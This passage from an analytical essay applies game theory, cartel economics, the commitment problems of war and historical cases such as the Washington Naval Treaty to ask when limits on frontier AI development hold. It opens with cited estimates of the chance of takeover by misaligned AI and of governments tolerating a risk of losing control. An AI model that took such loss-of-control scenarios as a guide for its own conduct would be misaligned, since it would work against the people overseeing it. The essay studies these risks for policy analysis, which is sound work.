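In all these models, the parties face the same danger and know how large it is. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs about it to later work. Estimates of the real danger vary widely. Gan cites an estimate of 75 percent from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, and one of 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give medians between 5 and 10 percent. These figures refer to different events and periods, which explains part of the spread but surely not all of it.

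A developer that thinks the risk is low has a respectable case for racing. If the effective hazard is below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, mutual racing earns both firms more than mutual pacing, so a firm that believes this would see itself as rejecting the rule rather than cheating on it. Gan's model leaves somewhat more room for agreement. At a 5 percent risk, the first month of delay from racing speed removes 0.31 percent of hazard, just above the 0.25 percent that a common rule would require. Even a sceptic might then accept a small joint slowdown, though a much smaller one than a developer that puts the risk at 75 percent would want. This result assumes a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, the requirement would be 0.83 percent a month, and a developer that puts the risk at 5 or even 10 percent would refuse.

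Public worry does not satisfy the condition, which has to hold for the people who decide how fast AI is developed. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites polls, looked up by an AI agent, in which 63 percent of Americans said that AI is advancing too quickly and 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday. It is also not enough for decision-makers to believe in the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and reports that the Trump administration already cites the risk of losing ground as an argument against regulation.

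Disagreement about the size of the danger can lead both firms to race even when their average estimate would support restraint. In the worked case, suppose one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.9. The first firm prefers to race because its estimate is below 0.5. The second would pace if the first did too, but its best reply to a committed racer is also to race, so the less worried firm determines the pace for both. The second firm would slow down alone only if it put the hazard above 1.

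Doubt about the rival's beliefs can be enough to cause this. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh give each firm some suspicion that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. In the case they study, two rational firms would both rather stop immediately, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster with certainty. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both possible. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes small. A sane firm that thinks the danger is a myth would behave the same way as a crazy type, and an outsider could hardly tell them apart.

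Worry about disaster can speed up a race if each developer thinks it is the careful one. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Suppose a developer believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.6, and that a disaster would be ten times as bad as the prize is good. Being first then has an extra value of 10 × (0.8 − 0.6), or twice the prize, and this premium grows as the developer's fear of disaster grows. Tan reads public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples, though this is an interpretation of their motives. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, even though at least one must be wrong. Like the rest of Tan's argument, the premium depends on the rival going ahead, and a developer who is sure of being the safest can still prefer that nobody deploys yet.

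A related objection is that waiting does not reduce the danger, even if the danger is real. In Gan's model, a slower takeoff is safer only because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, each added month only prolongs exposure to the danger, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. A developer that believes safety comes mostly from building and releasing stronger systems and learning from what goes wrong therefore has a reason to refuse a limit, even if it is not optimistic about the technology. Fudenberg and Koh exclude this objection by assuming that the threshold rises at speed g even when both firms have stopped.

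The last premise is that the winner can't escape the disaster. A government might reject it because it trusts its own controls and expects accidents to happen elsewhere, in which case it treats C as a loss that comes with a rival's victory. Or it might think that defeat would be as bad for it as disaster. In the moratorium model with W = 1, a joint pause between evenly matched states requires the drop from defeat to disaster to be at least 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. A government that regards subordination to its rival as the end of everything it values sees hardly any drop from defeat to disaster, so it will race at any level of technical risk that still leaves it a chance of winning.

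Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the estimate behind that attitude. They argue that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. The second point is stronger because a government can accept it without changing its mind about the stakes. If its own racing would convince the rival to race, it should compare a joint race with a joint pause. A state that fears defeat has no obvious reason to prefer an even race, which adds disaster to the ways it can lose.

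## How rapid change can end voluntary compliance

The compliance condition has so far assumed that payoffs are the same in every quarter. In frontier AI they change, so by December some developers may want to break a limit that all of them wanted to keep in January, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger. In the first example, the payoffs are 3 for mutual compliance (C), 5 for undetected cheating (T) and 1 for mutual racing (P). The discount factor d is 0.95 and the detection lag k is four quarters. The limit holds while dᵏ is at least the threshold, (T − C)/(T − P). The next table changes one thing at a time.

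| Change | dᵏ | Threshold | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.500 | yes |
| T rises from 5 to 12 | 0.815 | 0.818 | no |
| C falls from 3 to 1.7 | 0.815 | 0.825 | no |
| P rises from 1 to 2.6 | 0.815 | 0.833 | no |
| Each quarter carries a 15 percent chance that a breakthrough ends the interaction | 0.425 | 0.500 | no |
| All payoffs grow by 3 percent a quarter | 0.917 | 0.500 | yes |

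A new training method that let one firm pull far ahead within a year could raise T to 12. Breaking the limit would then be worth 60.8 in total, slightly more than the 60 for keeping it. Keeping the limit is worth more until T reaches about 11.8, which is more than double its original value. That threshold would rise to 15 with a lag of three quarters and to 41 with a lag of one quarter, though early discovery helps only if there is still time to respond.

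C could fall if customers lost interest in products that improve slowly. P could rise if demand for AI grew so much that even an all-out race paid well. Firms would then lose little from being punished, so they would gain by cheating even though the temptation payoff was still 5.

P may also rise for one firm alone. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, examines this in markets where firms keep prices high without a formal agreement. Competition authorities want such restraint to fail, but it depends on the same condition as an AI limit. A firm with lower costs is harder to discipline because it still makes money in a price war. Unequal capacity has a similar effect, since the larger firm gains more by cheating and its smaller rival can do less to punish it.

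In their two-firm example, if the smaller firm could not serve the whole market alone, the discount factor has to be at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the smaller firm's capacity as a fraction of the larger firm's. If the punishment comes after four quarters, the discount factor is 0.815. The understanding then survives when the larger firm has four times its rival's capacity, which requires 0.8, but not five times, which requires 0.833. Computing power is a kind of capacity, so a developer that builds data centers much faster than its rivals may stop complying with an agreement that it used to keep.

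### Breakthroughs and steady growth

In Ivaldi and colleagues' model of innovation, each period brings a chance ρ that one of two firms makes an invention that drives the other out of the market. The two firms are equally likely to make it, whether or not either has cheated. The inventor's profit, however large, adds the same amount to the value of complying as to the value of cheating, so it doesn't affect which is worth more. The invention matters only because it may end the arrangement, and this risk again lowers the discount factor, from d to (1 − ρ)d. The result is the same if an outsider makes the invention and drives out both firms.

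For two AI developers, the invention could be a system so capable that whoever has it no longer needs the other's cooperation. If the chance of this is 15 percent each quarter, the discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.8075, and the longest lag at which the limit holds in the base example falls from 13 quarters to 3. With a four-quarter lag, the limit fails once the quarterly chance exceeds about 11.5 percent.

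The model assumes that cheating does not help a firm win, which makes the limit easier to sustain. A developer that has raced in secret for a year is surely more likely to make the breakthrough. Suppose the breakthrough is worth 200 to the winner and each firm normally has a 7.5 percent chance of making it in a given quarter. If cheating raises a firm's chance to 10 percent and lowers its rival's by the same amount, each quarter of cheating adds 0.95 × 0.025 × 200, or 4.75, to the temptation payoff. The threshold then rises from 0.5 to 0.771, and the tolerable lag falls to one quarter.

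Steady growth works in the other direction. If every payoff grows at a known rate g per quarter, the future weighs more and the effective discount factor is (1 + g)d. At 3 percent a quarter, the factor rises to 0.9785. The original payoffs would then support a lag of 31 quarters instead of 13. With a lag of four quarters, the limit would survive a temptation payoff of up to 25 in today's terms instead of 11.8. (If payoffs grew faster than about 5.3 percent a quarter forever, the sums would be infinite and the comparison would break down.)

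Rapid progress alone therefore need not end compliance. Growth of about 17.6 percent a quarter would fully offset a 15 percent chance of a breakthrough, because 0.85 × 1.176 is about 1, but only if C grows along with T. If progress enriches only the firm that breaks away, T rises alone, as in the table's second row.

### Temptation in a boom

A boom raises today's payoffs more than tomorrow's. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) models a group of firms that keep prices high by threatening a permanent price war. Demand varies randomly, and all the firms see its current level before they act. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost the whole market, which is worth more when demand is high. Its punishment is the loss of future profits, which depends on average demand and so is the same in a boom as in a slump. When demand is high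 enough, a firm gains more by undercutting the monopoly price than it loses from the punishment.

The cartel can survive at that point if the firms are free to choose any price. They lower it until undercutting is no longer profitable, and higher demand requires a larger cut. If they can choose only between full cooperation and open competition, they compete whenever demand is above the cutoff. This is an argument for AI limits that can be loosened. Suppose T has risen to 12 and the firms relax their limit so that keeping it is worth 2.5 instead of 3, while cheating gains 4 a quarter instead of 9. The threshold drops from 0.818 to 4/5.5, or 0.727, so the looser limit holds where the stricter one would have failed.

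A smaller rise in the temptation to cheat (T) can break the base limit if it lasts longer. With a four-quarter lag before discovery, T has to reach only 11.8 if a breakthrough raises what a cheat earns throughout the lag. If T rose for just one quarter and then returned to 5, it would have to reach about 30.

The historical evidence includes a railroad cartel that carried grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. Rotemberg and Saloner's 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, compares economist Robert Porter's estimated index of the cartel's breakdowns with signs of demand. Railroads were busier when ice closed the competing route across the Great Lakes.

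| Year | Index of cartel breakdown | Wheat sent by rail (million bushels) | Days the lakes were closed, April to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 35 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 69 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 35 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 58 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 58 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 61 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 50 |

The cartel's three worst years were also its three busiest. Price wars could have caused the high shipments rather than the reverse, so the ice on the lakes is useful evidence because the railroads had no influence over it. The year 1883 looks like an exception, since the lakes were closed for as long as in 1884 and there was no price war, but the national grain harvest was 12 percent smaller than in 1884. Rotemberg and Saloner also cite the American car industry, where output rose by 45 percent in 1955 and fell by 44 percent the next year. Prices were consistent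 with competition in 1955 and with collusion in 1954 and 1956.

Seven years of railroad data and one boom in car sales are limited evidence. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later test on manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. However, prices in high-margin industries moved against the business cycle more than prices in other industries, as the model predicts.

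The assumption that future demand is independent of current demand is also doubtful. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, dropped it and found that the gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but that firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, when a price war would cost them little future profit. An AI developer that expects a boom to continue has large future profits to protect. A limit is probably most at risk when a developer thinks the market is about to peak, because the developer can gain a lot by breaking the limit now and has much less to lose afterwards.

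### When the parties can see the end

Rotemberg and Saloner suspect that the railroads could judge in midwinter, from the thickness of the ice, how long the lakes would stay closed. If they expected a price war later in the year, that was enough to start one immediately, for two reasons. The future penalty for cheating had shrunk, because prices were going to fall anyway, and customers who could store grain would wait for the lower rates.

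A known last quarter similarly removes the reason to comply in every earlier quarter. A detection lag shortens the reasoning needed to reach that conclusion. Suppose both developers know that a limit will end in three years and that each needs four quarters to discover a breach. Neither can discover cheating in the third year in time to punish it before the limit ends, so both cheat that year. A breach in the second year would be discovered only in the third, when both would be cheating anyway, so nothing deters it either. The same reasoning then removes the reason to comply in the first year. The argument takes three steps, whereas with immediate detection it would take twelve, and firms might reasonably doubt that their rivals would follow it that far.

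An uncertain end date weakens compliance much less than a known one. If the arrangement has a 15 percent chance of ending each quarter, it lasts just under seven quarters on average, and the base limit still holds if breaches come to light within three quarters. If everybody knows the arrangement will last exactly seven quarters, the limit fails no matter how quickly breaches come to light. A confident public forecast of when a decisive AI system will arrive could therefore weaken a limit more than a vague forecast with the same average date.

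### Followers who have not agreed

Growth by itself makes collusion easier, but growing markets also attract new firms. Ivaldi and colleagues think this is one reason courts have often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion. New firms make restraint harder to sustain even if they join it. When n equal firms share the profit from a high price, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, because each additional firm reduces the share a firm gets by complying and increases what it can gain by cheating. At the weight of 0.815 from the four-quarter lag, five firms could sustain the high price but six could not. The formula assumes that a cheating firm takes the whole market until it is detected, which would be extreme for an AI product.

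Newcomers that stay outside the agreement reduce its value to the firms inside it. If an outsider will drive profits down whatever the current firms do, those firms have less to lose by starting a price war. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, an outsider enters for one period at a time with probability μ, which raises the patience threshold to 1/(2 − μ). When entry is nearly certain, the threshold approaches 1 and no realistic degree of patience is enough to sustain the agreement.

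A limit on frontier AI can make this problem worse because the stricter it is, the sooner outsiders can catch up. Suppose an outsider working at full speed is four quarters of work behind. It catches up in four quarters if the members of the agreement stop, eight if they work at half speed, and sixteen if they work at three-quarters speed. If the members can predict when this will happen and expect to race from then on, they face a known last quarter, with the consequences already described. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shorten the gap because a follower can build on them without repeating the original training. The relevant measure is how long a follower takes to match the frontier, including any work needed to make a published model competitive.

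The prospect of a newcomer can also lead members to break an agreement well before the newcomer arrives. In *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, Vasconcelos finds that a future entrant can completely undermine collusion among existing firms, even when perfect collusion would be possible after entry. Breaking the agreement has an added benefit because the resulting price war makes the market less attractive and delays entry. AI developers might similarly race to keep a follower from catching up.

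However, this result depends on the punishment. Vasconcelos assumes grim trigger strategies. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (2014) instead uses optimal penal codes, the harshest punishments firms would be willing to carry out, and finds that collusion is easier to sustain before entry than after. Members with a strong enough response to cheating may therefore keep complying while a follower approaches, and struggle most to do so once it has caught up.

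### Power that shifts too fast for promises

Companies and governments that fear being overtaken could in principle accept compensation. For example, a leader might offer to share the profits from its future systems if the others keep the limit. But the offer is useless if the leader will later be strong enough to go back on it.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) examines this difficulty in relations between states. War destroys part of what states fight over, so some peaceful division is always better for both. They may fight anyway because neither can commit to honoring that division later. Powell argued in 2004 that the same mechanism explains breakdowns in models of coups, civil wars and interstate bargaining, and in 2006 he extended the argument to surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory.

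Suppose two states, A and B, share benefits worth 1 per period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the whole stream is worth 20. Either state can start a war, which destroys 20 percent of the stream and gives the rest to the winner. Each now has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 20, or 8, from fighting. But A's chance will jump to 80 percent next period, when it will be able to get 12.8 by fighting and will accept nothing less. The most that A can credibly offer B today is all of this period's benefits plus whatever A will not be able to claim later:

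1 + 0.95 × (20 − 12.8) = 7.84.

B can get 8 by fighting now, so it attacks. Both states would have been better off with a peaceful division that gave B slightly more than 8, but A would have had an incentive to abandon it one period later.

If A instead gains the same 30 percentage points over three periods, at 10 points each, it can let B have all the benefits in the meantime. A's best credible offer is then worth about 9.03, so B has no need to fight. The sudden shift causes war because A does not have enough time to compensate B before becoming too strong for B to hold it to its promises.

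Powell's general condition for this failure is

d·M_A(t + 1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)],

where V is the value of the whole stream and M_A and M_B are what the states can secure by fighting. The left side measures how fast power shifts toward A. The right side is the surplus that the states save by not fighting. In the sudden case the two sides are 4.16 and 4.

An advantage in striking first can produce the same result without any change in the states' underlying strength. A state that keeps negotiating gives the other side a chance to attack first, so each round of talks transfers power to the opponent. When war destroys 20 percent of the benefits and the states are very patient, no peaceful bargain is possible if attacking first, rather than second, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. In AI, a state might gain such an advantage through a breakout,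 which is a secret capability advance made while the others keep to the limit. Talks about a limit would then be risky for any government that suspected its rival of using the time to prepare a breakout.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, caution that large and rapid economic shifts in power are "exceedingly rare". That is a good reason not to treat every new model as a decisive lead, but past rarity is weak evidence about a technology that might speed up research itself. It is uncertain whether an AI lead would turn into military or economic power within months, but a rival could act on the mere belief that it would.

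Chadefaux (2011) asks in *Bargaining over power* why a rising state would not reassure the other state by limiting its own growth. States have created demilitarized zones and abandoned weapons programs for this purpose. In the example, if A stopped at a 70 percent chance of winning instead of 80, its best credible offer would rise to 9.36, well above the 8 that B needs. A leading AI country could offer to build fewer data centers, which would at least be a visible concession. But it would have to reassure others before its lead became decisive, when it might not yet know how much it would be giving up.

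### Rules that wear out while everyone obeys them

The changes described so far come from outside the rule. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, show how a rule can also change the conditions that keep it in force. They call these conditions quasi-parameters. People treat them as fixed from day to day, but the institution slowly alters them as it operates. Their examples include wealth, military strength and personal loyalties.

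An institution reinforces itself when these slow changes make people willing to follow it in a wider range of circumstances, and undermines itself when they narrow that range. Either process may leave behavior unchanged for a long time, because people keep following a rule while circumstances stay within the range. Greif and Laitin distinguish reinforcement from rising benefits. For example, a public pension scheme may help people live longer and have fewer children, which makes it less affordable, but the growing number of elderly voters can strengthen political support for it.

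The main historical comparison is between medieval Genoa and Venice, two trading cities whose powerful clans had to cooperate to profit from overseas commerce. In Genoa, where elected consuls governed from 1096, peace rested on mutual deterrence. Each main clan expected the other to seize the city if it could, and held back because the other was strong. Cooperation made Genoa richer, which made control of the city more valuable, so clans fortified their neighborhoods, recruited followers and taught their members to avenge insults.

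From 1154, an outside threat concealed the damage. The Holy Roman Emperor Frederick Barbarossa was trying to regain control of northern Italy, which gave the clans a strong reason to stay united, and Genoa kept growing richer. In 1164, civil wars in Germany drew the emperor's attention away, and the threat fell back to its level before 1154. The clans had been at peace under that level of threat, but now they had much more to fight over, and they went to war. The fighting was worst between 1189 and 1194.

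The Genoese then hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a year with his own soldiers and judges. He would side against any clan that tried to take over. He was paid at the end of his term, and a victorious clan would have had no reason to pay him, so he had an interest in keeping the clans balanced. This worked for a while, but the clans continued to arm while the balance held. They merged into larger alliances, and by the fifteenth century about thirty of these dominated the city. Commoners who had grown rich from trade also formed their own faction. Eventually no podestà could contain the rivalry, and the system collapsed.

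Venice gave its clans less reason to arm. Each clan expected the others to unite against any clan that tried to seize power, and the rules divided the profits of office among the clans regardless of their strength. To choose the Doge, the head of state, the Venetians drew a committee of thirty by lot from the Great Council, then went through nine more rounds of delegation and drawing lots. No family could have more than one member on any committee. Since clans could gain little by building up fighters or followers, they became less important and the arrangement grew more secure.

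The comparison explains the mechanism persuasively but is weaker as proof. Greif and Laitin acknowledge that Venice probably started with a less unequal distribution of wealth and military power, and with a series of able leaders. These advantages may explain part of its later success. Ferrara (2022), in *The Development of Political Institutions*, argues that accounts based on power need to include legitimacy, since people may support an institution because they think it is right. If developers' employees regarded a limit as a moral duty, it might last for a time after it stopped making financial sense.

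An AI limit could easily resemble Genoa's. If each developer keeps the limit only because its rivals could quickly start racing, each has a reason to stay ready to race too. It can buy chips, collect data and retain research teams without breaking any rule, and these steps make a later breach more profitable. Suppose this preparation raises T by 5 percent a quarter from its starting value of 5, while each developer assumes that the current value will last. With a four-quarter lag, the limit holds for 17 quarters and fails in the 18th. An outside observer would see full compliance for more than four years, then a sudden breakdown. A design closer to Venice's would share the gains from restraint without favoring the developers best prepared for the limit's collapse.

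Greif and Laitin give three reasons why behavior lags behind the conditions that support it:

- *Knowledge.* People cannot observe everything that affects others' choices, so they use past behavior as their guide.
- *Attention.* They do not reconsider every rule each time something changes slightly.
- *Coordination.* Even if they see that the old rule no longer fits, they may not know which new one the others would follow.

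Greif and Laitin add that people who do notice a change may have no incentive to point it out. For example, a developer that discovers how to race in secret with far fewer resources may have no reason to reveal it.

### Expected and unexpected change

Foresight can help or hurt a limit, depending on what the parties expect. If they expect all payoffs to grow together, the limit becomes easier to keep. If they expect T to outgrow C and P, they can estimate when the limit will fail, and that date acts as a known end. The limit in the Genoese example lasted 17 quarters only because the firms did not look ahead.

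A limit therefore lasts longer when change is unexpected, but there is less warning before it fails. Suppose two developers agree on an open-ended limit and plan to review it after three years. They expect T to grow by 2 percent a quarter, from 5 to about 6.3 by the twelfth quarter, which is far below the breaking point of 11.8. If T grows by 8 percent a quarter instead, it reaches 12.6 by then, and the limit fails just as the review is due. With a lag of two quarters rather than four, the breaking point would be 21.5 and the limit would last until the nineteenth quarter. After the first year, growth six percentage points a quarter above the forecast puts T only about 1.4 above its expected value, which looks modest because T can more than double from its starting value before the limit fails.

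The parties are also unlikely to be surprised at the same time. The developer with the most advanced system sees its own results first, so it may learn that T has jumped while its rivals still rely on the old estimate. It would then have a reason to break the limit before they have a reason to watch it more closely. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a surprise favors pacing rather than racing if new systems prove more dangerous than expected and firms recognize the danger before they are far beyond the safety threshold.

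### Competition in what the rule leaves out

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The treaty had to deal with both rivalry and changing technology. It set battleship tonnage in the ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy, and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each. The powers scrapped many ships and largely stopped building battleships for a decade.

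The 1922 treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number. Britain, Japan and the United States soon began building cruisers at or close to the maximum size, and a conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the three countries' cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan also planned a small aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, at about 8,000 tons because the 1922 treaty did not count ships under 10,000 tons as carriers. The London treaty removed this exemption before Japan had finished the ship.

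Competition moved to the ships the treaty left unlimited, but the battleship limits stayed in force for several years afterward. An unrestricted class of ships affects the compliance condition in two ways. Keeping the limit is less of a sacrifice, because a navy can seek an advantage elsewhere without cheating. The limit also achieves less, because rivals spend some of the savings on other ways to threaten each other. The cruiser race was cheaper than the battleship race it partly replaced, so the treaty still saved its members money.

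The treaty ended because Japan no longer accepted a lower ratio and wanted parity, not because of cruisers. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. During the notice period, Japanese designers were already planning the oversized *Yamato*. A notice period is meant to give the other parties time to adjust, but it also lets every party prepare for the date the limits end.

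The treaty's negotiators also misjudged which ships would matter most. They capped carriers but treated them as supporting vessels, and they let the United States and Japan convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them. By the Second World War, carriers had replaced battleships as the most important ships in the Pacific. Two of the six carriers that launched the attack on Pearl Harbor, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, were such conversions.

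A limit on the computing power used to train AI models could have similar gaps. Developers could still compete through better algorithms, better data or more computation when running the models. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the same uncertainty among firms that have tacitly agreed on prices. These firms may not know whether improving quality breaks the understanding. The naval powers needed eight years to bring cruisers under a limit, and in AI, competition outside the rule might become more important than competition within it in less time.

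## Agreeing on what counts as a breach

The naval treaties at least set their limits in tons and inches, which every admiralty understood in much the same way. AI developers have no such unit for the speed of progress. They need one most when either pacing or racing can sustain itself, as happens at intermediate hazards in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each developer then does what it expects its rivals to do, and it can't predict what they will do under a rule they may read differently.

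Suppose shared danger has changed the payoffs to the following, with the row firm's payoff first.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **Firm races** | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |

If its rival paces, a firm earns 3 by pacing and 2 by racing. If its rival races, the firm loses 1 by pacing and earns 1 by racing. When the firm thinks its rival will pace with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p − (1 − p) from pacing and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Pacing is therefore at least as good as racing when p is two-thirds or more.

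Both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. But a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race will race, because its expected payoff is 1.5 from racing and 1 from pacing. Game theorists call mutual pacing the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because both players earn the most there, and mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium, because racing is the safer choice for a player who doesn't know what the other will do.

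An unclear rule lowers p even when both firms are honest. Suppose a firm is 85 percent sure that its rival intends to keep the limit, and 80 percent sure that a rival with that intention would interpret the limit the same way the firm does. Then p is 0.68, which is barely enough for the firm to keep the limit too. If the 80 percent drops to 75, p falls to 0.64 and the firm races, although it trusts its rival's intentions as much as before.

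### Common knowledge and focal points

A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Without common knowledge, two firms can end up racing even when both want to pace. For example, an investor in both firms could privately tell the head of each that the other wants to pace. Each would then know what the other wants, but not that the other has heard the same about them. Each would expect the other to race out of fear, and so would race too. If the investor had told them both in the same room, neither would have had reason for that fear.

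Even then, they would have to settle on the same version of restraint. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point, an option that people expect one another to choose without discussion because it stands out. In a 1990 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked people to name a year or an English city. Many gave their year of birth or their home town. When the researchers offered money for matching an unknown partner's answer, most people chose 1990 and London.

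"No training run larger than the largest so far" is an obvious rule to coordinate on, unlike "no run more than 1.7 times as large". A complete halt is obvious too. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, at exactly the speed of safety research, is much less obvious, because two firms would first have to measure that speed and get the same answer. Developers might therefore find it easier to coordinate on a pause than on the milder rule that most of them would prefer.

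### Why scattered enforcers need a shared classification

When no outside authority punishes a breach, the other parties have to respond to it, often together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, studied this problem between rulers and citizens. Officials respect citizens' rights only if it is in their interest, and it is only if citizens would act together against a violation. Suppose a ruler can survive the opposition of one group but not of two. He takes land from the first group and gives part of it to the second. The first will resist only if it expects the second to join, but the second has gained from the seizure. Weingast treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem with unequal payoffs like these, which citizens find hard to solve without some organization. They need a known limit on what the ruler may do, which both groups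 treat as a reason to resist if he crosses it, whichever group is hurt.

A breach of an AI limit would also hurt some parties and benefit others. If the leading developer trained an oversized model, its closest rival would lose customers, but the developer's chip supplier would profit.

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) examines what a shared definition of a breach must be like. Hadfield and Weingast object that most models of reputation assume everyone agrees on what cheating is. In their model, two buyers deal with one seller, who sometimes has a chance to cut costs at a buyer's expense. No court can fine the seller, so a buyer can only stop buying for a period, which leaves the buyer worse off too. Each buyer has their own view of what counts as bad performance, which neither the other buyer nor the seller can work out.

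One buyer's boycott may be too weak to deter a seller from cheating. If the seller earns 10 a period from each buyer and saves 15 by cheating, a one-period boycott deters it only if both buyers join. But the second buyer can't join a boycott over a wrong it doesn't recognize, and the seller needs to know which acts the buyers will condemn in order to avoid them.

Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that announces which acts are wrongful but cannot punish anyone. If a buyer then fails to join a boycott, it reveals that it no longer finds the institution's classification worth defending. The other buyer gives up on boycotts, so the seller no longer has to fear one and both buyers lose their protection. Each buyer therefore has a reason to join a boycott even when the seller has wronged only the other.

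The public classification must be close enough to each buyer's private view that joining a boycott is worthwhile, but it doesn't have to match either view exactly. Suppose a purchase costs 6 and is worth 10, except that one time in ten the seller cheats and it is worth nothing. A purchase then earns the buyer 3 on average, which the buyer gives up once by joining a boycott. Complete protection from cheating would save the buyer 1 in every later period, worth 19 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. The buyer therefore gains by joining if the classification covers at least 3/19, or 16 percent, of the acts that the buyer considers wrongful. If there is also a 15 percent chance each period that a breakthrough ends the arrangement, the effective discount factor falls to 0.8075 and complete protection is worth only 4.2. The classification must then cover 72 percent of those acts. Rapid change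 therefore requires a more accurate classification, and it also makes accuracy harder to achieve.

Several features that philosophers associate with law follow from the model. The classification must be stable, clear and general enough to cover cases that nobody foresaw. It must also be neutral, so one buyer can't offer its own opinion as the standard. A developer's safety framework, as interpreted by the developer, fails that requirement. Hadfield and Weingast also find an unattractive feature, which is that the classification needs to cover only wrongs against parties whose help the punishment requires. A limit enforced by five developers could therefore ignore harm to countries where none of them is based.

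The economist Roger Myerson found something similar in contests for political power. A leader whom nobody can judge can recruit little support, because supporters expect him to deny what he owes them once he has won. He does better by organizing them into a court that could depose him. The leading developer might likewise win more partners for a limit by letting them judge its conduct together.

These models show that a shared classification can work once people expect one another to use it, but not how people come to expect that. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, acknowledge that they do not yet know how to build a legal order where none exists.

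### Punishing the innocent

Parties that agree on what a breach is may still be unable to tell whether one has happened. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that restrict output to keep their price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell whether the price dropped because a firm produced too much or because demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

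In the equilibrium of Green and Porter's cartel model, no firm ever overproduces, and every firm knows this. The firms therefore know that a low price was caused by weak demand, but they still punish one another with a spell of competition. If they forgave low prices because nobody had cheated, a firm could cheat safely, and some firm would. In Green and Porter's numerical example, firms observe prices weekly and a ten-week spell of competition breaks out about once a year, so they spend about a fifth of their time punishing one another although nobody has cheated. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the 1880s railroad cartel, so some of its price wars may have kept the cartel going rather than marked its failure.

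The same reasoning puts a price on false alarms under an AI limit. Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used before (3 for mutual compliance, 5 for cheating, 1 for mutual racing) and a discount factor d of 0.95. Each quarter, public evidence sets off an alarm with probability s if a firm has broken the limit and probability f if none has. After an alarm, both firms race for N quarters and then return to the limit. With these payoffs, complying is worthwhile when

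d(1 − dᴺ)(s − 2f) ≥ 1 − d.

The table assumes that a real breach sets off the alarm half the time. Without any restraint, a firm would earn 20 in total.

| Chance of a false alarm per quarter | Shortest spell of racing that deters a breach | Share of quarters spent racing | Value of the limit to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 quarters | 0 | 60.0 |
| 5% | 3 quarters | 13% | 55.2 |
| 10% | 4 quarters | 29% | 49.6 |
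| 20% | 15 quarters | 75% | 33.2 |
| 25% or more | none is long enough | – | – |

A few false alarms do little harm. But as they become more frequent, cooperation is worth less, so a firm loses less when a breach interrupts cooperation, and the punishment has to last longer to have the same effect. Once false alarms are half as likely as true ones, even permanent racing does not deter breaches.

Green and Porter assume a stable industry and a signal that every firm observes, but neither is guaranteed in frontier AI. The shared signal matters more here. If firm A sees an alarm and firm B does not, A starts racing, as the rule requires, and B thinks A has broken the agreement unprovoked. Executives would also find it hard to tell their staff to race in response to a rival that everyone privately believes is innocent.

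### Five things a limit could measure

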